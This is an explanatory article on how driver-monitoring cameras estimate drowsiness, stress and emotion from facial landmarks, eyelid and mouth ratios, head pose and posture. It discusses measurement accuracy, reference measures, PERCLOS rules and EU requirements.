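# Estimating a driver's psychological state from face and posture: signals, accuracy and limits

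## What driver-monitoring cameras try to estimate

A driver monitoring system uses a camera and software in a vehicle to estimate the driver's state, and it issues warnings. The camera usually sits on the steering column or in the instrument cluster and points at the driver's face. It works in near-infrared, light just beyond visible red, which can illuminate a face at night without dazzling the driver. Carmakers first used these cameras to check that the driver was facing the road. They then began estimating drowsiness, and researchers and some suppliers have since tried to estimate stress, anger and tension.

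Suppose a woman is driving on a motorway at three in the morning. A camera records her face many times a second, and software measures the gap between her eyelids in each image. Her blinks have grown slower over the past few minutes, and twice her eyes have stayed shut for most of a second. The software uses these measurements to estimate how drowsy she is. When the estimate passes a threshold, the car chimes and shows a coffee cup on the dashboard.

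### Signs, states and predictions

The closed eyes in this example are a visible sign that a camera can measure fairly directly. From that sign, the software infers a state, drowsiness. The warning is based on a prediction that the driver is now more likely to crash. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A driver squinting into low sun has half-closed eyes but may be wide awake, and a drowsy driver on an empty road may get home without touching a lane marking.

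*Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* (Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck, 2021) distinguishes between a driver's state, measurable indicators of it such as blink rate, and the sensors that measure those indicators. The state can be physical, physiological, psychological or behavioural. Of the 56 earlier reviews the paper covers, 44 dealt with drowsiness and 20 with distraction. Much of what researchers know about driver monitoring therefore concerns drowsiness.

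There is good evidence that drowsiness predicts crashes. *Convergent validity of video-based observer rating of drowsiness* (Uchiyama, Sawai and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 70,098 drivers in which drowsiness doubled the risk of a crash. That figure is an average over many people and trips. Because the risk on a single drive is small even when doubled, most correct drowsiness warnings will be followed by an uneventful drive.

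### Drowsiness, fatigue, stress and emotion

Halin and colleagues report that experts have no generally accepted definition of drowsiness or emotion, and that the literature is especially unclear about how drowsiness differs from fatigue. Drowsiness here means the tendency to fall asleep. Fatigue is broader and also includes tiredness from long or demanding work. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* divides fatigue by cause: monotony produces passive fatigue, prolonged activity produces active fatigue, and sleep loss produces sleep-related fatigue.

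Rest and inactivity normally relieve fatigue but make drowsiness worse, according to *EEG Signal Multichannel Frequency-Domain Ratio Indices for Drowsiness Detection*. A quiet stretch of motorway may therefore refresh a driver tired by city traffic but put a sleep-deprived one to sleep. Task-related and sleep-related fatigue have similar symptoms, according to *Unravelling the Complexity of Irregular Shiftwork, Fatigue and Sleep Health*, so the two drivers can look much the same and a camera has little evidence to distinguish them.

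Loose definitions also affect crash statistics. Uchiyama and colleagues cite figures showing that drowsiness accounted for 16 percent of crashes that involved the police in south-west England and 2.4 percent of crashes in the United States. They suggest that different criteria could explain the gap.

Arousal is the degree of bodily and mental activation, from near sleep to high agitation, and delight can raise it as much as fear. Stress is the response to demands that a person feels are straining or exceeding their ability to cope, such as merging into fast traffic while late for work. Tension can mean either a feeling of unease or a tightening of the muscles, and a driver in a cold car may hunch her shoulders without feeling uneasy. An emotion such as anger is usually briefer than stress and is directed at something, such as a van that cut in, while stress can last a whole commute without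 a particular object. Researchers do not always separate stress from emotion. Halin and colleagues, for example, list both stress and anger as types of emotion.

### The valence-arousal plane

Psychologists often describe a feeling by its position on a plane as well as by its name. In 1980 James Russell proposed the circumplex model of affect, in which words for feelings fall roughly in a circle on a plane with two axes. The horizontal axis is valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and the vertical axis is arousal. If both run from −1 to +1, a driver's feeling at a given moment can be written as a point (*v*, *a*).

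Calm lies at the lower right, pleasant and fairly low in arousal, perhaps at (0.6, −0.5). Anger and stress both lie at the upper left, unpleasant and high in arousal, with anger perhaps at (−0.6, 0.6). Sleepiness lies at the bottom, close to neutral in valence, perhaps at (0, −0.9). These coordinates are only illustrative.

Software that outputs only valence and arousal will have trouble separating anger, stress and fear, which lie close together. Calm and sleepiness are also close, and confusing them is more dangerous because the software could mistake a driver who needs help for one who doesn't. A driver on the edge of sleep doesn't always stay at low arousal either, because the unpleasant effort of keeping her eyes open may raise it again for a while. Psychologists also dispute how much a face reveals about emotion.

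### The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale

To measure sleepiness alone, researchers mostly use a single numerical scale. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) asks people to rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9. The table below paraphrases the version in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which sets EU requirements for drowsiness warnings and places the warning threshold at level 8.

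| Rating | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Extremely alert |
| 2 | Very alert |
| 3 | Alert |
| 4 | Fairly alert |
| 5 | Midway between alert and sleepy |
| 6 | Slightly sleepy |
| 7 | Sleepy, but staying awake is effortless |
| 8 | Sleepy, and staying awake takes some effort |
| 9 | Very sleepy, struggling hard not to fall asleep |

Åkerstedt (2024), in *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, describes how he and his colleagues built the scale. They wanted the top of the scale to be a state everyone would recognise, fighting sleep, because many other scales had vaguer endpoints. To compare the ratings with physical signs, they recorded brain activity and eye movements every two hours while people either sat looking at a spot on a screen or moved freely about the laboratory. Slow eye movements and alpha activity (a brain rhythm of roughly 8 to 12 cycles a second) increased as people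 approached maximum sleepiness, and the pattern was clearer when they sat still.

Later studies linked the scale to driving. On a rural road, a rating of 9 was associated with a 25 percent risk of crossing a lane marking within five minutes. In a simulator study of people driving home after a night shift, the first crash came at a KSS of 8.1. Åkerstedt regards ratings above 7 as dangerous and ratings of 3 or 4 as normal for the daytime. The ratings only rank levels of sleepiness, so the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 8 to 9.

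### Reference measures

To test an estimate, researchers compare it with a reference measure, which is a rating or recording that they treat as the driver's true state. Engineers often call this measure "ground truth", although it can itself be wrong.

Self-rating is the simplest way to measure drowsiness. Åkerstedt and his colleagues consistently found it the most sensitive indicator of worsening performance, particularly at the wheel, and he quotes the sleep researcher Jim Horne as saying that "people know when they are sleepy". Other researchers disputed that view, and some still do. *Data Fusion to Develop a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* reports that drivers often had a poor sense of their own drowsiness. It therefore averages the driver's rating with those of two trained operators and treats the result as the real level, though that average can still be wrong. Self-ratings are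 also several minutes apart, and asking for one may rouse the driver a little.

Trained observers can rate drowsiness without interrupting the driver. Uchiyama and colleagues, most of them at Toyota companies, had three experienced raters score five-second clips of drivers' faces on a five-point drowsiness scale. Quick eye movements and fast blinks were typical of the lowest level, while closed eyes and a tilted head were typical of the highest. The 17 drivers, all in their twenties, each completed eight simulator sessions. When the results are converted back to ordinary correlation coefficients, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship, the observers' scores correlated at about 0.76 with the drivers' own ratings on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS). The KSS correlated at only about 0.50 with eye closure and 0.24 with theta activity, a slower brain rhythm.

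The measures are loosely correlated. A correlation of 0.50 means that two measures share about a quarter of their variation. The study's conditions also favoured agreement, because nobody wore glasses and the analysis kept only people whose ratings had ranged both above and below the severe levels.

Brain recordings are an indirect measure of a driver's state, because electrodes on the scalp pick up voltages that someone has to interpret. In the Toyota study, the strength of brain rhythms varied so much between people that the link with drowsiness was hard to see when the researchers plotted everyone together. Heart recordings have a similar weakness as a reference for stress, because exertion, heat and coffee can also speed up the pulse. The EU regulation lets manufacturers use PERCLOS, the share of time in which the eyelids are at least 80 percent closed, as an alternative reference if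 they show that it is valid. If a camera system already relies on eyelid closure, testing it against PERCLOS comes close to comparing the system's input with itself.

Researchers can also try to produce the state in an experiment, for instance by keeping people awake. In *Observer Rated Sleepiness and Real Road Driving*, Anund, Fors and colleagues (2013) had 24 people drive the same Swedish motorway before lunch, later in the day and at night, with a safety driver beside them. Only seven completed the night drive. The same task affected the drivers very differently, so labelling every minute of night driving "drowsy" would be wrong for some of them at some times. Anger and stress are even harder to produce on demand, because the same traffic jam can infuriate one driver and bore another.

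Each of these methods records a cause of the state, an effect of it, or the driver's own report. None measures the state directly, so researchers look for agreement among several imperfect measures. After a career in the field, Åkerstedt still sees "a great need for a valid objective indicator of sleepiness".

### Counting the errors

A tester who has a reference measure can mark each decision right or wrong. The Swedish motorway study provides real counts, with a human observer doing the job that software would do. The driver gave a KSS rating every five minutes, and Anund and colleagues grouped the ratings into alert (1–5), first signs of sleepiness (6–7) and severe sleepiness (8–9). One minute before each rating, a researcher in the back seat with a video screen showing the driver's face scored the driver's behaviour on a matching three-level scale. In the table below, a rise in the driver's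 own category is the event to detect, and a rise in the observer's category counts as an alert.

| | Driver's rating rose | Driver's rating did not rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observer's rating rose** | 15 true positives | 84 false positives | 99 |
| **Observer's rating did not rise** | 74 false negatives | 748 true negatives | 822 |
| **Total** | 89 | 832 | 921 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the observer or system detects, here 15 of 89, or 17 percent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 748 of 832, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 15 of 99, or 15 percent. The false alert rate is the number of false alerts per hour of driving. The 921 five-minute periods total about 77 hours, so the 84 false alerts come to about 1.1 an hour.

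Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 83 percent here. An observer who never reported a rise would have scored 90 percent, because when an event is rare, reporting nothing is usually correct.

Precision also depends on how common the event is. Rises made up about a tenth of the periods in this study. If they had made up half, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a precision of 63 percent. A system tested mostly on very sleepy volunteers can therefore show much higher precision than it will have in ordinary traffic.

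This is a severe test of the observers, because a correct judgement that came one period early or late counts as an error. They did better on the broad trend, with an average KSS of 4.7 when they judged a driver alert and 7.5 when they judged the sleepiness severe. Some of the 84 false positives may also be cases in which the observer was right and the driver wrong, but the table can't show this because it uses the driver's own rating as the correct answer.

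### From Toyota's camera to the 2026 mandate

Toyota introduced a driver-facing camera in 2006 on the Lexus GS 450h in Japan. The camera sat on the steering column with infrared lamps and tracked the driver's face. If the car detected danger ahead while the driver was looking away, it warned the driver and then braked briefly. In 2008 Toyota added eyelid monitoring on the Crown to detect sleepiness.

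Other carmakers estimated drowsiness without looking at the driver. Volvo's 2007 system tracked the car's position in its lane, and Mercedes-Benz's 2009 system analysed steering movements (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025, *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*). Driver-facing cameras became more common from about 2018. The French brand DS put one in its DS 7 Crossback to look for drowsiness and distraction. General Motors used one on the 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, which steers the car on mapped highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Ford followed in 2021 with Blue Cruise. Automated steering made the camera more useful, because when the car holds its own lane, its path reveals little about the driver.

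European law then brought the technology to ordinary cars. Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU must have a distraction warning, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Service-Public, the French government's information site, describes the device as a camera behind the steering wheel. Carmakers can meet the EU's separate drowsiness requirement without a cabin camera, by using steering or lane data.

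The mandate covers the driver's gaze but not emotions. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), the system must normally warn a driver whose gaze stays low in the cabin for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more.

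## Turning a camera image into measurements of the face and body

A driver monitoring system processes each image in stages. Software finds the face, places points on it, and uses those points to calculate how the head is turned and how far the eyes and mouth are open. Most stages use the output of an earlier one, so an error of a few pixels in an early stage can cause a wrong estimate of eye closure. The table lists the stages in their usual order.

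| Stage | Input | Output | Typical error passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lighting | Near-infrared light reflected from the driver | An image, often 30 a second | Too few pixels on the eyes, glare, blur |
| Face detection | The whole image | A box around the face | A missed or badly placed face |
| Landmark detection | The image inside the box | Coordinates of facial points | Points a few pixels off |
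| Head pose | Landmarks and a 3D face | Three angles | A few degrees, more in extreme poses |
| Gaze | The eyes and the head pose | A direction | Several degrees |
| Eyelid and mouth opening | Landmarks | Two ratios | Changes caused by head angle |
| Action units | The face image and landmarks | A strength for each movement | A resting face taken for an expression |
| Body keypoints | A wider image | Coordinates of joints | Wrong positions for hidden joints |

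### Camera position and lighting

The camera needs a clear view of the driver's face and must not block the driver's view of the road. *Design and Implementation of Real-time Algorithms for Eye Tracking and PERCLOS Measurement* (2015) adds that the face should be in the centre of the image, vibration should be small, and headlights and street lamps should not shine straight into the lens.

Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overt Reactions*, filmed 30 people in a driving simulator from the steering wheel, the rear-view mirror and the left windscreen pillar. They analysed facial movement only from the steering-wheel camera because the other two views missed parts of the face. However, the driver's arm can block a camera near the wheel during a turn.

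The farther the camera is from the driver, the fewer pixels cover the eye. Suppose the image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 1.28 metres at the driver's face, so each pixel covers one millimetre. An eye 30 mm wide then spans 30 pixels, and its opening is perhaps 12 pixels high. Doubling the distance halves both numbers. *In-vehicle alertness monitoring for older adults* (2022) compared four camera distances between about 72 and 113 cm. Software found the face more often as the camera came closer, except that glasses caused trouble at the shortest distance.

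*Detecting Driver Drowsiness Based on Sensors* (Sahayadhas, Sundaraj and Murugappan, 2012) reported that ordinary cameras perform poorly at night and that the infrared lamps of the time were less dependable by day. In current systems, LEDs or small lasers emit very short, intense flashes at wavelengths of 850 to 940 nanometres, in step with the camera's shutter (*Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery*, 2026). A short exposure catches the whole flash but admits little sunlight, and it also reduces blur when the head moves.

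### Finding the face and its landmarks

A face detector locates the driver's face in the image and returns a box around it. If it finds no face, the later facial measurements are missing for that frame. In *Blinking Beyond EAR*, Wolter, Berrio Perez and Shan (2025) define the detection ratio as the share of frames with a detected face. Even with recordings made for drowsiness research, they had to rotate several videos by hand before the detector worked, and they dropped one participant whose face was too small in the picture.

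A second program, trained on large numbers of example faces, then places facial landmarks, which are points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. *STAG-Net* (Lindamulage, Mohottala and colleagues, 2026) used two common detectors, one that outputs 68 points and another, Google's FaceMesh, that outputs 478. A single ordinary camera doesn't measure depth, so both detectors estimate it for each point from the typical shape of a face.

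Soukupová (2016) states in *Eye Blink Detection Using Facial Landmarks* that the average error of a good landmark detector is usually below 5 percent of the distance between the eyes. If the eyes are 63 pixels apart, 5 percent is about 3 pixels, or a quarter of the height of a 12-pixel eye opening. When faces were so small that the eyes were less than 20 pixels apart, one of the two detectors she tested often confused open and closed eyes.

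### Head pose

Head pose is the direction the head points, usually given as three angles. Yaw is turning left or right, pitch is nodding up or down, and roll is tilting towards a shoulder.

The classical way to recover these angles is to fit a standard 3D face to the landmarks. As a driver turns her head, her nose tip moves further across the image than the corners of her eyes, because it sticks out further from the axis of the turn. The pattern of landmarks therefore contains information about the rotation. Software tries a rotation *R* and a position *t* for the standard face, calculates where each of its points *Xᵢ* would appear in the image, and compares that with the detected landmark *xᵢ*. It adjusts *R* and *t* to make the total squared error as small as possible:

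minimise Σ |*xᵢ* − π(*R Xᵢ* + *t*)|²

Here π is the camera's projection of a point in space onto the flat image. *Head Pose Estimation and 3D Neural Surface Reconstruction via Monocular Camera* (2024) describes how to do this fit and then convert the rotation into yaw, pitch and roll. With two cameras or a depth camera, software can locate the points in space before fitting the face, as in *Markerless Head Tracking for Accurate and Accessible Neuronavigation* (2026).

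*Bengal-HP_RU* (2026), which describes a collection of head-pose images, reports that the single-camera fit gives unreliable angles for unusual head positions, because the standard face is idealised and the calculation uses only a rough description of the camera. The fit can also return a flipped solution, in which the points match but the head faces an impossible direction. An annotator therefore checked the images and corrected the angles by hand, which is not possible when monitoring a driver in real time.

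Newer programs learn the relationship between landmarks and angles from examples. The best version by Lindamulage and colleagues had an average error of 3.5 degrees on a collection of recordings it had not trained on. The error fell to 2.4 degrees when the program trained on other people from the same collection. Both figures exclude frames in which the detector found no usable landmarks, and at extreme angles those failures were the main limit. The calculation needs little enough computing power to run in a car. A version using FaceMesh processed 111 frames a second on an ordinary processor, including the time to find the landmarks.

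All these angles are relative to the camera. Converting them into directions in the car requires knowing how the camera is mounted, and *InCaRPose* (2026) calls keeping that calibration consistent a key challenge. If the camera is on the steering column and the driver tilts the column by 5 degrees, the pitch estimate will be about 5 degrees off unless the software corrects for it.

### Gaze

Gaze direction depends on head pose and on how the eyes are turned within the head. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What Do You See in Vehicle?*, photographed 125 people with an infrared camera behind the steering wheel while they looked at numbered stickers around the cabin. Their best network had an average error of 6.7 degrees on people it had not trained on, and more than twice that when people wore sunglasses. At 70 cm, an error of 6.7 degrees is about 8 cm, enough to confuse neighbouring parts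 of the dashboard.

Gaze matters for detecting drowsiness because the upper eyelid lowers when a person looks down. Without a gaze estimate, software may mistake a glance at the speedometer for a closing eye.

### Eyelid opening

The most common measure of eyelid opening is the eye aspect ratio, the height of the opening divided by its width. Soukupová calculates it from six landmarks:

EAR = (|p2 − p6| + |p3 − p5|) / (2|p1 − p4|)

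Points p1 and p4 are the corners of the eye. Points p2 and p3 are on the upper lid, with p6 and p5 below them on the lower lid. The vertical bars mean the distance between two points in pixels.

An open eye might have corners at (100, 200) and (130, 200), which are 30 pixels apart. If the upper-lid points are at (110, 194) and (120, 194) and the lower-lid points are at (110, 206) and (120, 206), both vertical distances are 12 pixels and the ratio is (12 + 12) / (2 × 30) = 0.40. When the eye closes, both vertical distances might shrink to 1.5 pixels, and the ratio falls to (1.5 + 1.5) / 60 = 0.05. These values match the averages in Soukupová's hand-marked images, about 0.4 for open eyes and 0.05 for closed or closing ones. Because the ratio compares distances within the same eye, it stays the same when the driver moves closer to the camera or tilts her head towards a shoulder. Software usually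 averages the ratios for the two eyes.

If the detector places both upper-lid points of the closed eye 3 pixels too high, the distances become 4.5 pixels and the ratio rises to 0.15. A threshold of 0.2 would still classify the eye as closed, but with little room for further error. Raising the threshold could cause some people's open eyes to be classified as closed, because their ratio is low even when their eyes are open. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (2026) therefore sets the threshold separately for each driver.

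Soukupová found larger errors for closed eyes than for open ones, and she suspected that a detector is more likely to output open eyes when it fails. Mistaking closed eyes for open ones is worse for a drowsiness warning than the reverse, because the system could miss a driver who has fallen asleep.

A camera's frame rate also affects accuracy. A blink usually lasts 100 to 400 milliseconds, which is 3 to 12 frames at 30 frames a second but only 1 to 4 at 10. In computer-generated videos, Wolter and colleagues detected blinks with 95 percent accuracy at 30 frames a second and 51 percent at 10. The measured eyelid closing time was also 32 percent shorter at 50 frames a second than at 30, although the simulated blinks followed the same statistics. A rule tuned on one camera may therefore give biased results on a camera with a different frame rate.

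### Why head angle changes the apparent eye opening

When a driver turns her head away from the camera by an angle θ, the width of her eye in the image shrinks roughly in proportion to cos θ, while its height hardly changes. At 40 degrees, where the cosine is 0.77, an eye 30 pixels wide shrinks to 23, and the eye aspect ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.52 even though the eyelids haven't moved.

Lowering the head has the opposite effect. If the camera is level with her face and she lowers her head by 40 degrees, the height of the eye opening shrinks from 12 pixels to about 9 and the ratio falls to 0.31, so the eye looks partly closed. Real eyes are curved, so the actual changes differ somewhat.

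Turning the head can make a drowsy driver appear alert, since a drooping eye with a height-to-width ratio of 0.20 would measure about 0.26 at 40 degrees. The error depends on the angle between the face and the camera. If the camera is low on the steering column and points up at the driver, a slight nod may bring her face square to it.

Wolter and colleagues demonstrated the problem by moving a camera around a computer-generated head whose eyelids stayed fixed. The eye aspect ratio changed considerably. They instead fitted a plane to the 3D landmarks of each eyelid and measured the angle between the two planes, giving more weight to the eye in clearer view. For lids 60 degrees apart, this angle had an average error of about 3 degrees as the camera swept up and down or from side to side.

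The new measure was much less accurate for closed eyes. When the true angle was zero, the average error across head rotations of up to 40 degrees was 18.3 degrees. Wolter and colleagues count an eye as closed when the angle is below 20 degrees, so the average reading for a fully shut eye is just under the threshold, and many individual readings are probably above it. They attribute the errors mainly to small misplacements of the eyelid points and to the rough estimate of depth.

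### Mouth opening

The mouth aspect ratio applies the same idea to yawning. In *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision for Real-Time Detection of Fatigue, Distraction* (2026), the formula has the same form as the one for the eye:

MAR = (|p2 − p6| + |p3 − p5|) / (2|p1 − p4|)

For the mouth, p1 and p4 are the corners and the other four points are on the inner edges of the lips. A nearly closed mouth might be 50 pixels wide with the lips 2 pixels apart, which gives (2 + 2) / (2 × 50) = 0.04. In a yawn the mouth opens to perhaps 30 pixels and narrows to 40, so the ratio rises to (30 + 30) / (2 × 40) = 0.75. *InCarEmo* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one vertical distance instead of the average of two, so a threshold chosen for one version of the ratio may not suit the other.

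Speech and laughter also open the mouth, and a single image of a loud laugh can resemble the start of a yawn. The 2026 monitoring system therefore raises an alert only if the ratio stays high for a set time. When its developers tested it on still images, which can't show duration, only 37 percent of its yawn detections were correct, compared with 99.9 percent of its closed-eye detections. They attributed this partly to images in which something covered part of the face. This weakness matters for yawn detection because many people put a hand over their mouth when they yawn.

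### Action units and 3D face models

The Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, divides visible facial movement into action units. Action unit 4 is a lowering of the brows, and action unit 45 is a blink. Software such as the free program OpenFace estimates the intensity of a set of action units from an image of a face. An action unit describes only the movement and not its cause, so a lowered brow may come from anger, concentration or bright sun.

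The estimates fluctuate from frame to frame, so researchers smooth them, which affects what they can detect. Ngo and colleagues removed spikes with a five-frame filter, then applied a second filter with a cut-off of 0.1 hertz, or one cycle every ten seconds. That cut-off is low enough to flatten individual blinks almost completely, so the smoothed signal for action unit 45, which measures blinking, is closer to a running average of how much a person blinked.

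Action units and simple distances also often fail to separate a person's identity, head pose and expression, according to *Combining Facial Videos and Biosignals for Stress Estimation During Driving* (Valergaki, Nicodemou and colleagues, 2026). A man with naturally low brows may seem to be frowning, and so may a woman who has lowered her head.

A 3D face model tries to separate these causes. It describes any face as an average face plus two sets of adjustments:

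face shape = average face + identity adjustments + expression adjustments

The software then rotates and positions this shape to match the head in the image. Identity adjustments cover features such as nose length and should stay constant throughout a drive, while expression adjustments change from frame to frame. Valergaki and colleagues ran a program called EMOCA on infrared videos of drivers and kept 56 numbers for each frame, 50 for expression and 6 for the pose of the head and jaw. They left out the identity numbers, so two drivers making the same expression should produce similar values.

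The separation is imperfect because one image can have more than one explanation. For example, a long chin and a slightly dropped jaw can look much alike from the front. The numbers are also harder to interpret than action units, because each describes a pattern of change that may spread over much of the face, and a person watching the video can't easily check its value.

### Upper-body keypoints

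Body keypoints are like facial landmarks, but for the body. A network takes a wider image and outputs the positions of joints such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists. If the shoulders are 400 pixels apart in the image and one is 35 pixels lower than the other, they are tilted by about 5 degrees.

A camera facing the driver measures a sideways lean well and a forward lean poorly, because leaning forward mostly makes the body look a little bigger. *Driver-Net* (2025) uses three cameras in a simulator built around a real Jaguar. The front camera records head pose, one behind the shoulder records the hands, and one on the passenger-side windscreen pillar records posture, including whether the driver is sitting upright. Production cars with a single camera aimed at the face capture much less information. Many networks also output a position for a joint even when the steering wheel or a thick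 coat hides it.

### Networks that go straight from pixels to a label

Some systems skip the measurements and use a neural network that takes in an image, or a few seconds of video, and outputs a label such as "drowsy" or "angry". Training adjusts the network until its labels agree with the ones people gave the example recordings.

Yang and colleagues use both methods. For fatigue, their software calculates the eye and mouth ratios and PERCLOS from landmarks and passes them to a small classifier. For distraction, a large vision network processes the whole scene, because facial landmarks contain no direct information about a phone or a cup in the driver's hand. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) also warns that landmarks alone may not be enough when something covers the face, the light changes or drivers differ greatly.

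The explicit measurements are easier to check. If a car wrongly warns a driver that she is drowsy, an engineer can look at the frames and see whether the eyelid points were on her eyelids. A network that outputs only a label provides no intermediate measurements to check. It may also have learned a coincidence, such as linking dark images to drowsiness because all the drowsy recordings came from night drives. The recordings by Yang and colleagues show 25 people acting from scripts in parked cars, so a network trained on them may partly learn how those people act tired. Landmark detectors are also trained networks and can be biased, but their mistakes are visible as misplaced points.

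### Confidence and lost tracking

Many detectors output a confidence value, often between 0 and 1, with each result. The system can then ignore a landmark with a low value or give it less weight. A confidence of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of being right only if developers have compared the values with actual results and corrected them. Confidence in the tracking is also different from confidence in the driver's state, since software can locate the eyelids precisely and still have weak evidence of drowsiness.

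Trackers often lose the driver's head in ordinary driving. Shabani and Farhani (2026), in *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human–Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts*, recorded ten drivers for 10.5 hours with a gaze tracker mounted on the windscreen. The tracker lost the driver's head 8.5 percent of the time, typically when the driver turned to check a mirror or blind spot. Eye-tracking glasses kept recording where the drivers were looking, so the researchers could test ways of filling the gaps.

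When the gaze signal was lost, assuming the driver was still looking at the last known position gave a typical error of 334 pixels in an image 1,600 pixels wide. Assuming her eyes had continued their last movement in a straight line gave 359 pixels. A network that combined her earlier eye movements with a live view of the scene reduced the error to 176 pixels, or 10.5 degrees. That understates the error to expect in a car, because the scene camera was on the driver's glasses and turned with her head. With the view frozen at the moment of loss, the network's error was 211 pixels.

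Forecasting of this kind helps little with eyelids, because a view of the road may suggest where a driver is looking but not whether her eyes are shut. Marking the frames as missing is safer for eyelid measurements, but the result then depends on how the software counts them. Suppose one minute of video should contain 1,800 frames, but 300 are lost and the software detects closed eyes in 180 of the remaining 1,500. Leaving out the missing frames gives 12 percent closure, counting them as open gives 10 percent, and counting them as closed gives 27 percent.

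Leaving out frames in which the system loses track of the face is reasonable if the loss has nothing to do with the driver's state, as with a quick look over the shoulder. It can mislead when a driver falls asleep and her head drops out of view, because the missing frames are the ones that would show she is asleep. After a long gap, a cautiously designed system stops relying on its last estimate, alerts the driver that monitoring is unavailable, and uses other evidence such as steering.

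## Drowsiness from eyelids, yawns and head movement

There are good physiological reasons to expect drowsiness to change how a driver's eyelids move, and measuring eyelids accurately helps road safety only if it does. The changes differ between people and can appear late.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Sleepiness depends mainly on how long a person has been awake and on the time of day. Sleep pressure builds during waking hours and falls during sleep. The body clock, a rhythm of about 24 hours, promotes wakefulness in the day and evening and sleep at night. In 1982 the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély combined these two influences in the two-process model. A common version puts sleep pressure *S* on a scale from 0 to 1:

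awake: *S* = 1 − (1 − *S*₀) × exp(−*t* / 18.2)

asleep: *S* = *S*₀ × exp(−*t* / 4.2)

Here *t* is the number of hours since the person woke up or fell asleep, and *S*₀ is the sleep pressure at that moment. A woman who sleeps from eleven at night until seven every morning wakes with a pressure of about 0.09 and goes to bed at about 0.62. If she stays up to drive, the pressure reaches only 0.70 by three in the morning. She is much sleepier at three than at eleven mostly because of her body clock, which still promotes wakefulness in the late evening but is near its lowest point at three. By eleven the next morning her sleep pressure is 0.81, yet she may feel more alert than she did before dawn.

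The simple model leaves out the sleepiness many people feel in mid-afternoon. Sahayadhas and colleagues report that drivers are three times more likely to fall asleep between two and six in the morning, or between two and four in the afternoon, than at ten in the morning or seven in the evening. Later versions of the model therefore add a 12-hour rhythm, along with sleep inertia, the grogginess just after waking. Some also include a sleep debt that builds up over several short nights. The processes interact, so the sleepiest hours of the night impair people more when they have been awake for a long time. Abe's 2023 review, *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, adds light, posture, motivation and mental workload as influences. A car has a clock but usually no record of when the driver last slept, so it has to detect sleepiness from its effects on the driver.

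### Why the eyelids slow down

A small muscle needs a steady stream of nerve signals to hold the upper eyelid up. When alertness falls, the signals weaken and the lid droops. In a blink, this muscle relaxes briefly while another muscle around the eye pulls the lid shut, and then the first muscle raises it again. In a drowsy person, the lid tends to fall and rise more slowly and stay down longer.

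Eyelid movements also indicate changes in the brain. In the scanning studies of sleep-deprived people that Abe describes, slow eyelid closures coincided with weaker coupling within one brain network and weaker separation between that network and another that directs attention. Eye closure also correlates with how poorly sleepy people respond to sounds, even though they can hear with their eyes shut. A driver whose eyelids are closing slowly may therefore be slow to react to a horn as well as to brake lights.

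Drowsiness comes in degrees and can last for hours. A microsleep is a lapse into sleep of a few seconds, and the person may not be aware of it afterwards. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 90 metres during a three-second microsleep. Some researchers detect microsleeps by looking for slower brain waves, while one study in Abe's review counted any eye closure longer than half a second. Sleep proper is sustained and has several stages. Wierwille and Ellsworth (1994), in *Research on Vehicle-Based Driver Status/Performance Monitoring*, state that a driver will most likely be either awake or in stage 1, a light transitional sleep that usually lasts several minutes at most. The eyes often roll slowly from side to side in this stage.

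### One minute of PERCLOS

Walter Wierwille's group at Virginia Tech developed PERCLOS as a measure of drowsiness in drivers and calculated it minute by minute:

PERCLOS = time with the eyelids at least 80 percent closed / total time

Suppose a camera records a driver for one minute. Her eyelids are at least 80 percent closed for 0.1 seconds in each of 15 ordinary blinks, and for 0.4, 0.8, 1.3 and 2.0 seconds in four slow closures. The blinks total 1.5 seconds and the slow closures 4.5 seconds, so PERCLOS is 6.0 / 60, or 10 percent.

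If the software instead counts an eye as closed at 70 percent, each blink counts for a little longer, about 0.13 seconds, and each slow closure for 0.2 seconds longer. The six seconds the driver spent with her lids about 75 percent closed also count, though the 80 percent threshold excluded them. The table gives the result for the same minute under several rules.

| Rule for counting closure | Seconds counted | PERCLOS |
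|---|---|---|
| At least 80 percent closed, blinks included | 6.0 | 10.0% |
| At least 80 percent closed, closures under 0.25 s left out | 4.5 | 7.5% |
| At least 80 percent closed, closures under 0.5 s left out | 4.1 | 6.8% |
| At least 70 percent closed, blinks included | 13.3 | 22.2% |
| At least 70 percent closed, closures under 0.25 s left out | 11.3 | 18.8% |

*Evaluation of a Fatigue Detector Using Eye Closure-Associated Indicators* (Dziuda, Baran and colleagues, 2021) cites 15 percent as a usual sign of fatigue, though some reports use 11 percent. The same eyelid movements put the driver in the example above both limits under the 70 percent rules and below both under the 80 percent rules.

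Abe found that studies used different rules for deciding when an eye is closed. Some counted it as closed when it was less than 20, 25 or 30 percent open, others when the software couldn't find the pupil or when the eye aspect ratio fell below a set value. Some measured the opening against the driver's wide-open eye, others against the width of the iris or the pupil. Some left out blinks shorter than 250, 400 or 500 milliseconds. Sampling rates ranged from 2 to 120 times a second, and at 2 or 3 times a second many short closures fall between samples.

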